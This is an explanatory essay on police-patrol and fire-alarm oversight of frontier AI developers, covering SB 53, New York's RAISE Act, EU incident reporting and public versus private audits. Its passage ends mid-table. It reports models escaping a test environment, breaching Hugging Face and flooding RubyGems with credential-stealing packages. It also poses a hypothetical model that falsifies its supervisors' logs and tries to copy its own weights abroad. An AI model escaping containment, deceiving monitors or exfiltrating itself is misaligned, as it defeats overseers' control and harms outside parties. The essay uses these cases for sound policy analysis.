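# Fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight of frontier AI

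## The two kinds of oversight and how they apply to AI developers

Police-patrol oversight and fire-alarm oversight are two ways of monitoring someone whose work nobody can watch all the time. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer inspects, tests or audits a sample of the work on its own initiative. An overseer that relies on fire alarms sets rules that let other people notice and report trouble, and looks closely only after a report. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the terms to describe how the United States Congress supervises federal agencies. Other scholars have since applied them elsewhere. For example, *Police Patrols & (and) Fire Alarms in the NAAEC* (Raustiala, 2004) uses them to study a North American environmental agreement. Governments now have a similar problem with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable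 general-purpose AI models. Officials cannot observe every training run, and much of the information they would want is on the companies' own computers.

### The puzzle about Congress

In 1984, Congress did not seem to be doing its job of overseeing federal agencies. A 1946 statute had given its standing committees a duty of "continuous watchfulness" over them, yet scholars and even members complained of neglect. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight* (2010) quotes Thomas O'Neill, Speaker of the House from 1977 to 1987, as saying that members had "shied from both the word and deed of oversight". MacDonald and McGrath (2016) think the complaint mistaken, and cite Bibby, Lowi and Ogul as making it between 1968 and 1976. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of anonymous graduate-student notes and so a weak authority, lists three explanations for the apparent neglect,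 all of which the 1984 article rejected: policy had become too complex for legislators to supervise the officials who carry it out, Congress wanted to keep the bureaucracy out of politics, and Congress was too decentralized to build strong overseers.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought the critics had mistaken a preference for one kind of oversight for neglect of all oversight. Magazinnik restates their definitions in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, an MIT lecture course. Police-patrol oversight is centralized, active and direct, and it takes considerable resources. Congress reads documents, commissions scientific studies, observes agencies in the field and holds hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups do the monitoring, by giving them access to information, standing to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and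 help in acting together. McCubbins and Schwartz also assumed that members of Congress want re-election, and so claim credit and dodge blame, and that agencies act as Congress's agents. They concluded that legislators would prefer fire alarms, which take few of their resources and please constituents, and that the bureaucracy is highly accountable to Congress.

Later work supports their claim that Congress was not idle better than the reason they gave for it. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) found in an exploratory analysis that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. MacDonald and McGrath say that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring, sometimes because an aggrieved group has pulled an alarm and sometimes because an agency has failed. These findings don't show that alarms alone would have kept the agencies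 in line. Oversight is also hard to count because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, much of it happens in hearings and informal meetings that nobody labels as oversight.

Suppose a professor has a teaching assistant mark the work for a course. If the professor waits for students to complain about their grades, she is relying on a fire alarm, an example from Cameron and Gordon's *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021). If she re-marks every tenth script herself, she is conducting a police patrol. Cameron and Gordon note that students complain about unexpectedly low grades but not about unexpectedly high ones. Re-marking a sample could reveal both kinds of mistake.

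### Who informs the overseer

Political scientists describe such arrangements in terms of principal and agent. The principal delegates a task or sets the rules, and the agent does the work, which the principal cannot fully observe. Magazinnik's examples include a manager and an employee, and Congress and the bureaucracy. Because the agent knows more than the principal, it can slack or pursue its own aims, much as a driver with new insurance may take more risks. Cameron and Gordon add the sentinel, meaning anyone placed to sound an alarm. The students are sentinels, but a sentinel can also be a member of the body being watched. Cameron and Gordon describe an argument by Cross and Tiller about American appeals courts, where three judges decide a case together. Cross and Tiller argue that when a judge who agrees with the Supreme Court's doctrine dissents, she alerts the Court that her two colleagues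 may have departed from it.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, identify three ways a principal can get information, all with serious drawbacks. The principal can monitor the agent directly, which takes time and effort and loses part of the benefit of delegating. It can rely on the agent's own report, but the agent, who probably has the information, may be reluctant to share it. Or it can listen to a knowledgeable third party, which avoids the time and effort of monitoring but gives that party a chance to mislead the principal for its own ends.

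In police-patrol oversight, the principal gathers information by monitoring the agent directly. Lupia and McCubbins class reports from the agent and reports from outsiders as fire alarms, because in both cases the principal receives a signal from someone who already knows. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) mentions the distinction as background and counts only third-party reports as alarms, though its subject is governments' own use of AI in administration, not the oversight of AI companies. The wider definition is more useful for frontier AI, because the developer is often the only party that knows what happened.

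Lupia and McCubbins built a formal model of what depends on these signals. Policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and each player wants the outcome closest to its own ideal point. An agency has proposed a new policy, and the legislature does not know whether the proposal is nearer to its ideal than the existing policy is. A fire alarm knows the answer and tells the legislature "better" or "worse", truthfully or not. The legislature may then spend resources to learn the truth itself before accepting or rejecting the proposal. It can use a patrol, an alarm, both or neither. If investigating takes too many resources, and the alarm's message is worthless because the alarm has no reason to be honest, the legislature must decide without knowing which policy is nearer to its ideal. Its formal power to reject bad proposals then does it no good. Lupia and McCubbins say that delegation in that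 situation is equivalent to abdication.

### From federal agencies to AI companies

Carried over to AI, the regulator is the principal and the frontier developer is the agent. The sentinels are the developer's employees, outside researchers, the people who use the models and the people whom a model has harmed. Writers on AI governance seldom use this vocabulary, so the labels are an interpretation of their proposals. Treating the company as the agent does have support on other grounds: Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers and not particular models or their uses. (The saying that there is "no fire alarm for AGI", or artificial general intelligence, is a different use of the phrase: it means that no clear public signal will tell everyone that such a system is close.)

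The two kinds of oversight fit AI developers imperfectly, first because the agent is a private company. Congress requires federal agencies to work partly in the open. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule must give notice, ask interested people for comments and expose its draft to public criticism. Lupia and McCubbins remark that officials must at least keep a paper trail. Congress also has its own auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which examines agencies' books and carries out special investigations when members ask.

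A frontier AI developer is not carrying out a task that government delegated to it, and its principals, in the ordinary sense, are its owners. It is the regulator's agent only because the law sets rules for its conduct. Unless a statute requires it, the company need not announce a training run or invite comments on one, and it can protect its methods and test results as trade secrets. Lawmakers therefore have to create the access to information that McCubbins and Schwartz list as part of fire-alarm oversight, over the company's objections if necessary.

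The classic sentinel is a constituent who knows that an agency's decision has hurt them and has a representative to complain to. An AI developer's mistake may also hurt someone who never bought its product or agreed to its terms. If an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital and steal its records, the patients may never learn that a model was involved.

Someone who learns of a danger from AI still needs somewhere to complain. An American who wants to challenge a regulatory decision in federal court must generally show damage to his own interests, and concern for the general welfare is not enough. Lupia and McCubbins describe how environmental statutes loosened this requirement so that citizens could sue over general environmental quality or the interests of an endangered species. Some federal agencies even set up offices to help such litigants with resources. Lawmakers who want fire-alarm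 oversight of AI must similarly decide who may complain about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone in particular.

### Sorting the arrangements: who starts the looking

Most of the oversight arrangements that governments have adopted or scholars have proposed for AI are either police patrols, in which the overseer or someone acting for it looks for problems without waiting for a complaint, or fire alarms, in which the overseer looks because it received a report.

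An incident report is a developer's notice to an authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has happened. Article 55(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* values such duties because a regulator may otherwise not know that a model is dangerous, and so have no reason to ask about it. Under the sorting rule, an incident report is an alarm that the developer itself sounds, even when the law requires it, because the AI Office still begins to look into a particular incident in response to a notice.

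Patrols take more forms. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* discusses supervisors, who are regulatory staff with government-granted powers to gather information and significant discretion. These officials are patrolling when they demand documents unprompted. A government tester who evaluates every frontier model before release is also patrolling. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to give this role to CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The testing would still be a patrol because the term describes how an overseer gets its information, whether or not it has the power to stop anyone.

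Scheduled audits by private firms are hard to classify. In one family of proposals, which AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes, the state sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organizations, which compete to certify developers against them. Lupia and McCubbins ask whether the principal paid for the knowledge or received a signal. By that test the audit looks like an alarm, because the regulator pays nothing and hears from an informed third party. But the auditor comes on schedule whether or not anybody has complained, and can find trouble that nobody else had noticed, so the sorting rule makes the audit a delegated patrol. The regulator still has to take the auditor's word, and the AI Frontiers article objects that auditors have a conflict of interest if developers choose them. The General Accounting Office, by contrast, answers to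 Congress rather than to the agencies it audits.

A published safety plan, in which a developer sets out the tests it will run and the precautions it will take, gives sentinels a standard to cite when they complain. An employee who knows that a promised test never took place can point to the promise, instead of saying only that she thinks the company is careless. The plan itself is neither a patrol nor an alarm, since its existence alone doesn't make anyone start looking.

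### What has to happen before an alarm works

Someone has to see the hazard and report it, and the regulator then has to believe the report and act in time. Peterson similarly writes of oversight in general that principals can discipline agents only when deviations can be "detected, documented, and credibly acted upon". If, for illustration, each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). A system can therefore fail more often than it succeeds even when no part is conspicuously weak.

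Trade secrets make problems harder to see. Reporting can also fail because nobody has settled what must be reported. The Institute for Law & AI says that the European reporting duty depends entirely on the meaning of "serious incident". The Institute for Security and Technology sees the same difficulty in the phrase "critical safety incident", and compares it with a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report four years after it passed. Reports can also be hard to believe because, as Lupia and McCubbins stress, anyone with private knowledge has an opportunity to misrepresent it.

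Once someone raises a complaint, somebody in authority has to act on it. Hall and Miler (2008), writing about Congress, argue that procedures may reduce the need for individual legislators to intervene in agency decisions but do not eliminate it, and that the procedures occasionally depend on such interventions. A complaint accomplishes little if the regulator who receives it lacks the staff or the will to pursue it.

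In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the legislature hears the alarm before it accepts or rejects the agency's proposal, and the model assumes that delay does no harm. But an AI developer may have already released a dangerous AI model, or started using it internally, by the time anyone reports it. The regulator could then believe the report but be too late to do more than investigate the damage.

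## The case for relying on alarms: published disclosures and incident reports

An inspector who reviews an agency's decisions one by one will spend most of her time on decisions that nobody minds. Magazinnik summarizes McCubbins and Schwartz as arguing that if Congress waits for complaints instead, it examines only what its constituents care about, and interest groups bear the cost of monitoring.

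Inspecting a sample also misses violations. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, five of them unlawful, and an inspector checks 50 at random. She will find an average of 0.25 violations a year (5 × 50/1,000), and none in about three years out of four. If each unlawful decision hurt somebody who had a 50% chance of complaining, Congress would hear of an average of 2.5 a year. Relying on complaints only works when people know they have been hurt and by whom, which is a fair assumption for a farmer who has lost a subsidy but less so for many harms from AI.

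Complaints can also show legislators what their law means in practice. Congress often states its goals so vaguely that an inspector could not tell a violation from a permissible choice. According to Wikisum's anonymous notes, McCubbins and Schwartz thought that such violations are hard to detect unless a third party complains, and that a complaint also usefully identifies the agency or citizen involved.

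A breach in 2026 gave California officials a concrete case for testing their definition of a reportable AI incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state executive order, N-9-26, has since called for an updated definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like that one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

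### Why frontier AI may strengthen the argument

To inspect an AI developer well, a regulator needs people who understand systems that few outside the companies have built. Regulators have few such people and compete with developers for them. An alarm lets the regulator use the expertise of whoever noticed the problem, including the developer's own staff.

Even a well-staffed regulator would struggle to say which models are safe. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill on frontier models. Weak science is a serious problem for approval before release and a smaller one for disclosure. An official who must approve or refuse a model can decide no better than the tests allow, whereas a disclosure rule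 requires the developer to explain what it tested and found, so readers can judge the tests for themselves.

A duty to publish current practice also keeps up with the technology, because the disclosures change as the practice does. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to provide for updating their thresholds over time, and for replacing the measure if it stops working. Their examples of frontier models in March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were out of date well before the end of 2026. A regulator who had written a detailed technical standard around those models would be rewriting it by now.

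Disclosure rules also burden developers less than prior approval does. Under SB 53, a company can release a finished model the same day it publishes the paperwork, whereas a prior-approval rule would make it wait for an official's decision. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill a "very light-touch approach" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently or in enough detail, so for them the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

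These arguments do not justify relying on alarms alone, and the California report, whose motto is "trust but verify", does not propose doing so. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to publish information, and they want a system for reporting harms after release, since even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every bad outcome. They also want independent checks of developers' safety claims, and legal protection ("safe harbors") for the outsiders who carry them out.

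SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, and the committee lists that requirement first among the provisions legislators dropped to address opponents' concerns. Under the final text, a large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and state in its release reports how far they were involved. A developer that used no outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

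### How SB 53 works, step by step

The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law centers on catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

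A large developer starts by publishing a frontier AI framework, which describes how it handles ten matters. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must comply with the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

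Developers also publish a transparency report before or when they release each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators.

Readers can raise an alarm by comparing these two documents. Say a framework promises that outside biologists will test every model before release. If the report for a new model mentions no outside evaluators, any reader can see the broken promise without access to the company's computers, and can complain to the Attorney General. If the report falsely claims that the biologists tested the model, the company has broken a second rule, and the biologists know the claim is false. The weak point is that the company chooses what to promise.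 Since it can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

The third duty is the incident report. A critical safety incident is any of four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
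- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, which may be long after it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority, which could be the police. The report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short, plain description. The developer doesn't have to amend the report when more facts emerge.

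Members of the public can use the same channel. The California Governor's Office (2025) says it is for reporting "potential" critical safety incidents, which is more inviting than the statute's wording. Under the statute, a report includes the reasons the incident qualifies, and a user who has watched a model behave strangely will rarely know whether the behavior demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The statute separately protects certain employees who report dangers.

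Companies do not have to publish transparency reports for models they use only internally, because that duty begins at release. Large developers must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. An earlier draft would have made those assessments public. LawAI sees a loophole in the word "any" because a developer has to summarize only the assessments it chose to conduct, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

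Finally, the law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and bars large developers from misleading anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organization METR, quotes the penalty clause, under which a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the duty to report incidents and the ban on false statements about risk also bind smaller frontier developers.

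### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it is quite similar to California's law, but it requires developers to write more detailed frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

The European duty differs more. Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The specific deadlines come from a Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined to sign the Code and must show compliance another way. Kodama and Chen list the deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

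Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, then submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and the corrective measures taken or recommended. A Californian official who receives a short, plain statement gets much less information.

But the European rules depend on the definition of a serious incident, and LawAI argues that this definition does not fit general-purpose models. The drafters of the AI Act first wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as a program that screens job applicants. They added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 but never adapted the definition. An incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical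 infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" here appears to mean physical objects. If so, a model could break into a company's servers and steal its data without causing a serious incident.

The European Commission noticed the problem, and its guidelines also treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, giving a model's copying of its own parameters as an example. The Code has similar wording. Neither document binds companies or courts, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer would be unwise to ignore its reading. LawAI thinks that reading is right and that it covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, but would like the AI Office to say so plainly.

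OpenAI reported one attack by its agents on an outside system but not another, though the same rules applied to both. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. It did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, but two incidents are too few to establish that, and the company may have had other reasons.

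### One near miss under the different definitions

Suppose a developer is using an unreleased model for ordinary programming work. The model falsifies the log that its supervisors read, then tries to copy its own weights to a rented server abroad. A firewall blocks the transfer, and nobody is harmed. Most people responsible for safety would want to hear about this.

Three of SB 53's four categories don't apply because nothing harmful has resulted. The fourth might, because the model deceived its developer to subvert monitoring, and did so during ordinary work rather than in a test designed to provoke deception. It applies only if the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Lawyers could argue that it does, because a model willing to falsify its logs is plainly more dangerous than anyone had thought, or that it doesn't, because the firewall worked. LawAI complains that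 a developer can't make this judgment with confidence.

New York's shorter deadline makes no difference if the incident isn't reportable. To the extent that New York's definition of a reportable incident follows California's, a developer there would face the same argument about whether the incident qualifies, with less time to resolve it.

The EU AI Act's own definition does not cover the episode, since the attempt led to none of the four results. The Commission's guidelines mention self-copying, but the copy failed, and LawAI says the AI Office should clarify how near misses are treated. LawAI would count a near miss when it indicates a material increase in the systemic risk that the model poses. It is also uncertain whether the Act, which applies to models placed on the EU market, covers a model that a company uses only internally.

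The answers change as the outcome gets worse. The table assumes that each law covers the model.

| Outcome | SB 53 | AI Act's own definition | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firewall blocks the copy | Only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Unclear |
| The copy succeeds and nobody comes to harm | Same test, probably easier to meet | Probably not | Yes, if the breach is "serious" |
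| Someone uses the copy to cause a death | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The duty to report is clearest in the table's bottom row, where a report can do least for the victim. This was a choice in California, where legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, again to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The narrower definition spares officials many trivial reports, but it also removes much of the early warning that makes an alarm useful.

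LawAI proposes to fix this with a list of observable events that a developer would have to report whether or not harm followed: any theft of unreleased weights, any circumvention of the developer's controls by a model, and any autonomous cyberattack. The developer would also report near misses that it considered material to public safety. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, because SB 53's reporting duty may not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. SB 53's duty applies only to models above 10^26 operations, and public data do not confirm that this model exceeded that threshold.

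### The developer decides first

Under all of these definitions, the company that caused an incident is the first to judge whether it counts, which critics of alarms dislike. A developer that expects an investigation, bad press or a lawsuit has a strong incentive to decide that it doesn't.

Defenders of disclosure can answer that false statements are punishable and that other people can contradict them. The point about punishment fits the theory well. Lupia and McCubbins argue that a lie needs a motive as well as an opportunity. Lawmakers cannot remove the opportunity, but they can reduce the motive with a fine. SB 53's fine may be too small to do this, since one million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as large. If admitting a danger would delay a major release, a company might prefer to risk the fine for one false statement, although lying would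 also put its reputation at risk and could lead to further violations.

A developer can also withhold a good deal without lying. Failing to report a qualifying incident is a violation, but when it is unclear whether an incident qualifies, as with the falsified log, the developer can decide that it does not, and the state may never learn that there was a question.

Others can contradict what a developer says in documents that the public can read. Outside evaluators can check what a transparency report claims about their work, and researchers can test a released model against the company's published results. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years.

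The case for relying on alarms is much weaker for documents that companies file privately. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from California's public records law, so an engineer at another company who could spot a false account of an incident will probably never see it. LawAI points out that officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers exposed to the same failure. There are decent reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it, and companies may write more candidly if their reports stay confidential. But secrecy leaves the state to catch errors itself. SB 53 does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report, although the California Department of Justice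 and other agencies have general investigative powers.

The same secrecy makes the law's early record hard to judge. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the legislature its first annual summary of incidents until January 2027, and it will anonymize and aggregate the information. In Europe, a developer has used the channel at least once, when OpenAI sent its notice about Hugging Face. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duty only since August 2026.

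Lawmakers could also encourage companies to report incidents by reducing the legal risk of doing so. Under the European Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further and protecting companies from sanctions for what they report, as aviation regulators do. That might lead companies to report incidents they know about but would rather keep quiet. It would not help with incidents they have not noticed, and because California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. LawAI would therefore also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

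## The case for direct inspection

An inspector can find incidents that a developer's poor monitoring has missed, which matters most when the first noticeable event might be a catastrophe. Complaints work well for small, frequent harms. If a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 claims a year, officials can find the fault after ten complaints, pay those ten people, and spare most of the other 90. With an engineered epidemic, officials have no minor early harms to learn from. If the first alarm to reach California concerns an event above the state's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, officials can investigate the event but can't prevent it.

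Someone who prefers alarms could answer that smaller warnings usually come first. That may well be true of AI, and a model's failed attempt to copy its own weights would be one such warning. But the developer may not have to report it under the current definitions. Inspectors could find it by reading a sample of the developer's logs or testing the model themselves, whether or not it met the legal definition of an incident.

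### Complaints follow what people can see

A politician who relies on outside signals will hear about some of an agency's mistakes more readily than others. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, examine a politician who knows less than the agency about what it regulates and follows its work through cues from the media, interest groups and constituents. They conclude that when this outside information is lopsided, her rules for intervening become lopsided too, which makes the agency's decisions biased and inconsistent. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue that bias and inconsistency also arise when politicians have simple oversight tools and receive signals that are crude compared with the complexity of what the agency regulates.

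A made-up example, simpler than anything in their models, shows how both faults can arise. Suppose an agency decides whether to allow new products. Each product is worth 10 to the public and an accident would do 100 of harm, so the agency should allow any product with less than a 10% chance of an accident. Only the agency knows that chance. The politician sees accidents but can't tell a sensible risk that turned out badly from a reckless one, so she punishes the agency for every accident. The officials mind the punishment as much as the harm. An accident therefore counts as 200 to them instead of 100, and they refuse any product with more than a 5% chance of one.

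The same agency also regulates a second kind of product, whose victims fall ill years later and never learn why. The politician hears nothing about these victims, but she does hear from manufacturers when the agency refuses a product, and she penalizes the officials by 10 for each refusal. Allowing a product with accident probability p is worth 10 − 100p to them and refusing it is worth −10, so they allow anything below 20%. The agency is now too strict about one hazard and too lax about the other, although its officials understand both perfectly and care about the public. Nobody in this example misjudges a probability, so agencies can overreact to well-publicized accidents even without the public's exaggerated fear of rare dangers, which people often blame.

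If the politician could see the agency's own estimate of each risk, she could fix the problem by punishing only the approvals where that estimate was above 10%. News of an accident doesn't include the estimate, but someone who inspected the agency's files would find it.

In AI, this lesson applies most directly to legislators who oversee a regulator. A company can complain the same day the regulator delays its release, but nobody complains when the regulator passes a model that makes a biological attack slightly easier. The students' complaints about their grades were one-sided in the same way, and Cameron and Gordon report that Prendergast modeled the same bias among the clients of government agencies. A similar bias can arise when the regulator oversees developers. A user can take a screenshot of an offensive answer, but can't see whether the company keeps its weights on a badly protected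 server. A regulator that waited for complaints would therefore hear far more about offensive answers, even if the server endangered more people.

Even a complaint that reaches the right office may not get a response. Bellodi's *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* uses 13 million public comments on agencies' proposed rules to show that members of Congress respond selectively to alarms.

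Regulators may also soften their decisions to prevent complaints. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models a regulator who wants to decide well but also wants others, such as future employers, to think she is competent. She should be tough on a firm if its costs are low and generous if they are high. The firm knows its costs, but she has only an imperfect estimate, which is more accurate if she is competent. The firm makes it known that it will publicize her mistake if she is tough when its costs are high, and will otherwise stay silent.

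In an example with invented figures, able regulators read the costs correctly 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, half of all regulators are able, and observers assume each regulator follows her reading. Observers learn nothing from a generous decision, so they put the chance that she is able at 50%. If she is tough and the firm stays silent, they raise it to 60%. If the firm exposes a mistake, they cut it to 20%. A weak regulator who reads the costs as low and acts on it can expect an average of 44% (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20), which is below 50%, so generosity is safer for her reputation. An able one can expect 56%, so she has no reputational reason to avoid being tough. Weak regulators can't always be generous, because toughness would then prove ability and they would want to be tough too. In equilibrium they sometimes follow their reading and sometimes ignore it, so the firm gets generous treatment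 too often even without bribing anyone.

Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. When the companies' costs are falling, commissioners with longer terms should open more price reviews if they fear for their reputations, but fewer if the companies are buying them off. Longer terms went with more reviews, and an extra year in office went with a saving of about $20 a year for the average household. Electricity is very different from frontier AI, but an AI regulator would also face well-informed companies with ready access to the press. An auditor who checked a sample of the regulator's lenient decisions would make it harder for a weak regulator to hide its weakness by being lenient.

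### Inspection as a deterrent

Inspection can improve even conduct that no inspector examines, just as a teaching assistant who doesn't know which scripts the professor will re-mark has a reason to mark them all carefully. The usual way to estimate this deterrent effect is to multiply the penalty by the chance of detection. Suppose a developer has broken a promise in its safety framework, faces California's maximum fine of $1 million, and thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will find out. The expected fine is $50,000. If inspections raise the chance to 50%, the expected fine rises to $500,000 without any change in the law. But inspection cannot make up for a penalty that is much too small.

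Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, adds the complication that some firms can influence how easily a regulator can monitor them. More thorough inspections push such a firm toward more transparent technology, but more frequent inspections may push it the other way. Once the firm has adjusted, more frequent inspections or stiffer penalties can worsen its environmental performance.

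An AI developer could similarly adjust by changing what it records. If inspectors come often but read only existing logs, each detailed log gives them another chance to catch the company, so the company has a reason to keep fewer. It might even run fewer tests on its own models. Missing logs protect it less from inspectors who run their own tests and question the engineers. A regulator with a fixed budget may therefore do better with a few deep inspections than with many brief ones, and should also require companies to keep the records inspectors will need.

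### Which audits a government should run itself

Inspectors need not all be government officials. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes, most of them American, to see when governments do the work themselves. They divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking the company's claims was costly, and the audit involved sensitive information. They call this combination of conditions "criticality".

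In civil aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. In cybersecurity for nuclear power plants, they collect evidence alongside the operators' staff and judge it themselves. At the other extreme, private auditors collect and judge the evidence for radio equipment under a public body's supervision, because there are too many devices, of too many kinds, for officials to test each one, and the potential harm is relatively low.

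Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step rule. A government should first ask how critical an audit is, then ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access to do it, and then choose an auditor accordingly. Under this rule, officials would take a direct part in AI tests that cover critical risks, such as those to national security, and require more than ordinary access to a model. Black-box testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box testers can also analyze its internal workings, and gray-box testers have a level of access between the two. Such testing can reveal how to misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and leaked test questions could end up in the model's training data.

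They would leave other work to private auditors under public supervision. Those auditors could check a company's risk management procedures and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models). Other industries have long audited procedures and security, and running benchmarks requires little sensitive access.

The comparison is a weaker guide than the rule implies. Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing but not whether it works, and they assume that a regime is effective when its auditors suit its conditions. They also could not place AI precisely on their scale, which runs from 1 to 3 and averages the four conditions with market concentration, public attention and the rarity of auditors' skills. Nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66 and power-grid cybersecurity 1.86, but advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it might need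 more public involvement than nuclear cybersecurity or less than power-grid cybersecurity. The comparison doesn't establish whether the catastrophic risks are real, though anyone who thinks they are will read the results as a case for government inspectors.

Stein and colleagues expect a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union to need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains critical and a few companies dominate it. They scaled the number of public auditors in each American regime to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion.

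| Regime | Public auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Auditors' access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | On demand |
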